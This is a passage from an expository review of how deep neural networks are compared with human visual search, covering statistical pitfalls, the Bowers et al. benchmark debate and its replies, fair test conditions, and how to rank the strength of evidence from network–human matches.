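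The choice of layer can also create a false match. Suppose that each of 16 layers has a 5% chance of showing a human-like effect by luck. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one of them would show it is

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$$

Layers in a real network are related, so the true figure would usually be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a layer using one set of searches and testing it on another.

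Some scores also don't reflect the size of the effects. People's slopes for the colour, conjunction and 2-among-5s tasks are about 1, 9 and 43 ms per item. A network with slopes of 40, 41 and 42 would correlate perfectly with them in rank but show no pop-out. Gupta and colleagues' asymmetry index likewise depends only on the ratio of two slopes.

Psychologists can also adjust the models they build by hand to fit the data. For the 2-among-5s task, Kieras and Meyer first chose a value for the visibility of the digits that roughly reproduced the reaction times. They then added accidental wrong key presses, followed by crowding, and adjusted the settings at each step. They had independent evidence for these limits on vision and movement, so the model is more than an exercise in curve fitting. But its close fit is weaker evidence than it would have been if they had fixed every setting in advance.

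### Benchmarks and controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues argue more broadly against deep networks (networks with many layers) as models of human vision. Supporters of these models often point to benchmarks such as Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour. Bowers and colleagues object that these benchmarks average over many kinds of image, so it is unclear which features produced a high score. They want researchers to rely on controlled experiments, which change one property of an image at a time to test a hypothesis.

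Their strongest evidence comes from networks that learned to classify photographs by small added patches of pixels instead of by the objects shown. Some of the same researchers had trained such networks in earlier work, placing each patch so that its position indicated the object's category. The researchers then compared one of these networks with neurons in monkeys. For each system, they measured how different its responses were to every pair of images, then correlated the two sets of differences. With the patches in suitable positions, the network scored about as well as networks trained on normal photographs.

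The same caution applies to the ranking of 26,675 object pairs by search time. That study also compared distances in a network with human distances, although its images had no planted patches.

Benchmark scores can depend heavily on the data. Bowers and colleagues cite a network that ranked in the top 10 on one test of early visual cortex and outside the top 110 on another.

Bowers and colleagues argue that feedforward networks lack human limits on attention and short-term memory, and that recurrent networks with an attention mechanism had not yet explained how item features affect response times in visual search. DCnet has since shown some effects of this kind in colour search. Bowers and colleagues also say that reaction times in conjunction search suggest serial attention because they rise with set size, an inference Townsend warns against. A controlled experiment can show that set size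 affects reaction time without identifying the mechanism.

Search experiments already meet much of their demand because they vary set size, similarity, or the roles of target and distractor. The problem returns when researchers combine all the conditions into one correlation.

### The replies

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, reply that Bowers and colleagues criticise networks without offering a better model. They argue that a theory of vision must eventually start from images, and that separate explanations of carefully drawn stimuli cover almost none of the images people can see. They see no conflict between benchmarks and controlled experiments, because researchers can turn any pattern of behaviour into a benchmark. They had begun to turn the findings that Bowers and colleagues listed into benchmarks, and some networks already matched people on one test of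 shape perception to within the noise in the human data. They acknowledge that networks have no standard way to predict reaction times, and make developing one a goal for Brain-Score.

Bowers and colleagues partly answer the demand for an alternative by pointing to psychological models that explain many experiments but cannot take photographs as input. They object that benchmarks exclude such models from the start. Visual search illustrates the trade-off, since Kieras and Meyer's hand-built model can answer "absent" but eccNET, which works from pixels, cannot.

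A search benchmark could satisfy both sides if it scored the differences between conditions instead of averaging over them. For example, it could score the slopes for trials with and without a target separately, and do the same for misses and false alarms.

In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that failures of particular networks cannot refute neural networks as a class. Networks can in principle carry out any computation, so each one is a separate hypothesis. Failures can also lead to better models: after researchers found that networks relied too much on texture, they developed training methods that increased reliance on shape. This is a good defence of continuing the research, but the argument also implies that one network's match with people supports that network's mechanism rather than neural networks in general.

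Researchers disagree about whether progress will solve the problem. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) reject both exaggerated claims and the pessimism of Bowers and colleagues, because networks often overcome their limitations within a few years. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that networks' strategies are becoming less like people's as the networks grow larger and more accurate. *Thinking beyond the ventral stream* (2023) recommends keeping deep learning but training networks on problems that vision evolved to solve, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions.

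In the reply most relevant to set-size effects, *Implications of capacity-limited, generative models for human vision*, German and Jacobs (2023) favour models that learn to reconstruct images while storing only limited information. They report that a theory of how best to use such limited storage predicted human set-size effects that a model based on Bayesian decisions did not explain. Eckstein's noisy observer fitted its set-size effects without a capacity limit. Both accounts predict that accuracy falls as items are added, so the fall cannot decide between them.

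### Unequal test conditions

A mismatch can also mislead. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes a system's internal knowledge and abilities (its competence) from its behavior in a particular test (its performance). Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they have some understanding of gravity that poor control of their hands can hide. A network may likewise fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability researchers want to measure.

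Firestone proposes three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. Researchers can give the machine human limits, as eccNET does by blurring the image away from the centre of gaze. They can give people the machine's limits, for example by showing a display too briefly for eye movements. Or they can adapt the task to each, even if that means using different images.

Testing people and networks on different images can make the comparison fairer, as an experiment with small pieces of photographs shows. People's ability to recognise an object drops sharply when the piece becomes slightly too small, whereas networks' ability seemed to decline gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. When another team chose pieces to suit a network, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

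Comparing people and a network on identical displays may be unfair if one distinguishes the items much less clearly than the other. Researchers could adjust the difference between target and distractor until people and the network are equally accurate with one item, and then add distractors. This would separate the effect of set size from a difference in basic sensitivity. A test on identical displays would still be needed to find out whether the network distinguishes the items as people do.

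Equal conditions also require giving people and networks the same task, but in Jain's thesis only the people had to find the odd bar out. That difference could matter a great deal if CNNs are poor at comparing items with one another. Firestone describes a test in which nine CNNs performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find easy. He concludes that unequal conditions do not explain the failure. Bowers and colleagues report that some later networks learned the task but often failed on new kinds of shape.

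Making test conditions equal for people and networks can make the comparison less informative about normal vision. In one study that Firestone describes, researchers altered pictures to fool networks that processed them through a simulated retina. When people saw the pictures briefly, the alterations misled them too. Wichmann and Geirhos object that the experiment used very short exposures and pairs of similar categories, such as cats and dogs, so people often made errors even on unaltered pictures. If a test is hard enough to make people fail, their errors may resemble a network's for reasons that have little to do with how they normally see.

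A network should also be compared with how people actually perform. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability. People miss some targets in crowded displays, so a network that never misses matches them less well than one that sometimes does.

### What one network can prove

Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish tools from models. A tool helps researchers do something, such as measure the similarity of two photographs, and it does not have to work like the brain. A model expresses a theory of how the brain works. VGG-F can therefore be a good tool for choosing distractors even if people represent photographs differently. Wichmann and Geirhos also distinguish prediction from explanation. Researchers may be unable to say why a network with millions of weights predicts behaviour well.

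They point out that if one network performs a task, this proves that such a network can do it, but one network's failure proves little about the rest, since another architecture or training set might have succeeded. They also criticise the continued use of AlexNet as a default, because newer networks are closer to people on most measures. The large set-size effects that Põder found for simple features in AlexNet are therefore better evidence about that network and its training than about CNNs in general.

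A good match from a recurrent network also doesn't show that people need recurrence. A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a deeper feedforward network that has one set of layers for each step and gives the same answers. The two can differ greatly in how much hardware they need and how easily they can stop early, which matters for reaction time.

In 2023 Wichmann and Geirhos judged the deep networks of the time to be promising but not yet adequate models of human object recognition. Their judgement did not cover visual search, but one of their arguments suggests a demanding test for it. They imagine choosing one set of images that only people recognise and another that only networks do. Researchers could similarly look for search displays on which a network and a rival model make opposite predictions, and then measure people's reaction times on them.

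### Ranking the evidence

The value of a match depends on how likely it would be if the network did not work like people. A simple measure is

$$\text{strength} = \frac{P(\text{match if the mechanism is shared})}{P(\text{match if it is not})}$$

A single matched curve is the weakest evidence that a network shares the human mechanism. If a network with that mechanism would match a rising line 90% of the time, and one with another mechanism would match it 60% of the time, a match favours the human mechanism by a factor of only 1.5. That factor falls towards 1 if researchers can adjust the conversion from network output to milliseconds until the line fits, because almost any network would then match.

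**Matching many effects with one fixed model** is stronger evidence than matching one. Five independent matches, each with a factor of 1.5, would multiply to about 7.6. The effects must be different enough to count separately, and the model must keep the same settings for all of them. eccNET's results on search asymmetries partly meet these conditions. It used one set of weights and constants for all six experiments, but two of the experiments shared the same pair of target bars.

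**A successful prediction of new human data** is better still, because researchers cannot adjust the model to results they do not have. Petilli and colleagues met this condition by choosing their photographs with a network's similarity measure before testing people. The predicted effects appeared, which supports using the measure to predict search. The most valuable predictions would be surprising ones that rival models contradict. If other mechanisms would produce the result only 10% of the time, a single success has a strength of 9.

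Changing a network's training or architecture can show why an effect occurs. When Gupta and colleagues rotated the training photographs, eccNET's lighting asymmetry reversed. A correlation between reaction times could not have shown that the asymmetry depended on the training images. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, found human-like colour categories in a network trained to recognise objects, but not in one trained to sort scenes. The training task therefore seems to matter, not just exposure to coloured images.

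Such experiments establish what causes the network's behavior. They provide the best evidence about people when a corresponding change in human experience has the same effect. To test this for the lighting asymmetry, researchers would need to predict how search times differ in people with unusual visual experience, then give those people the same task as the network.
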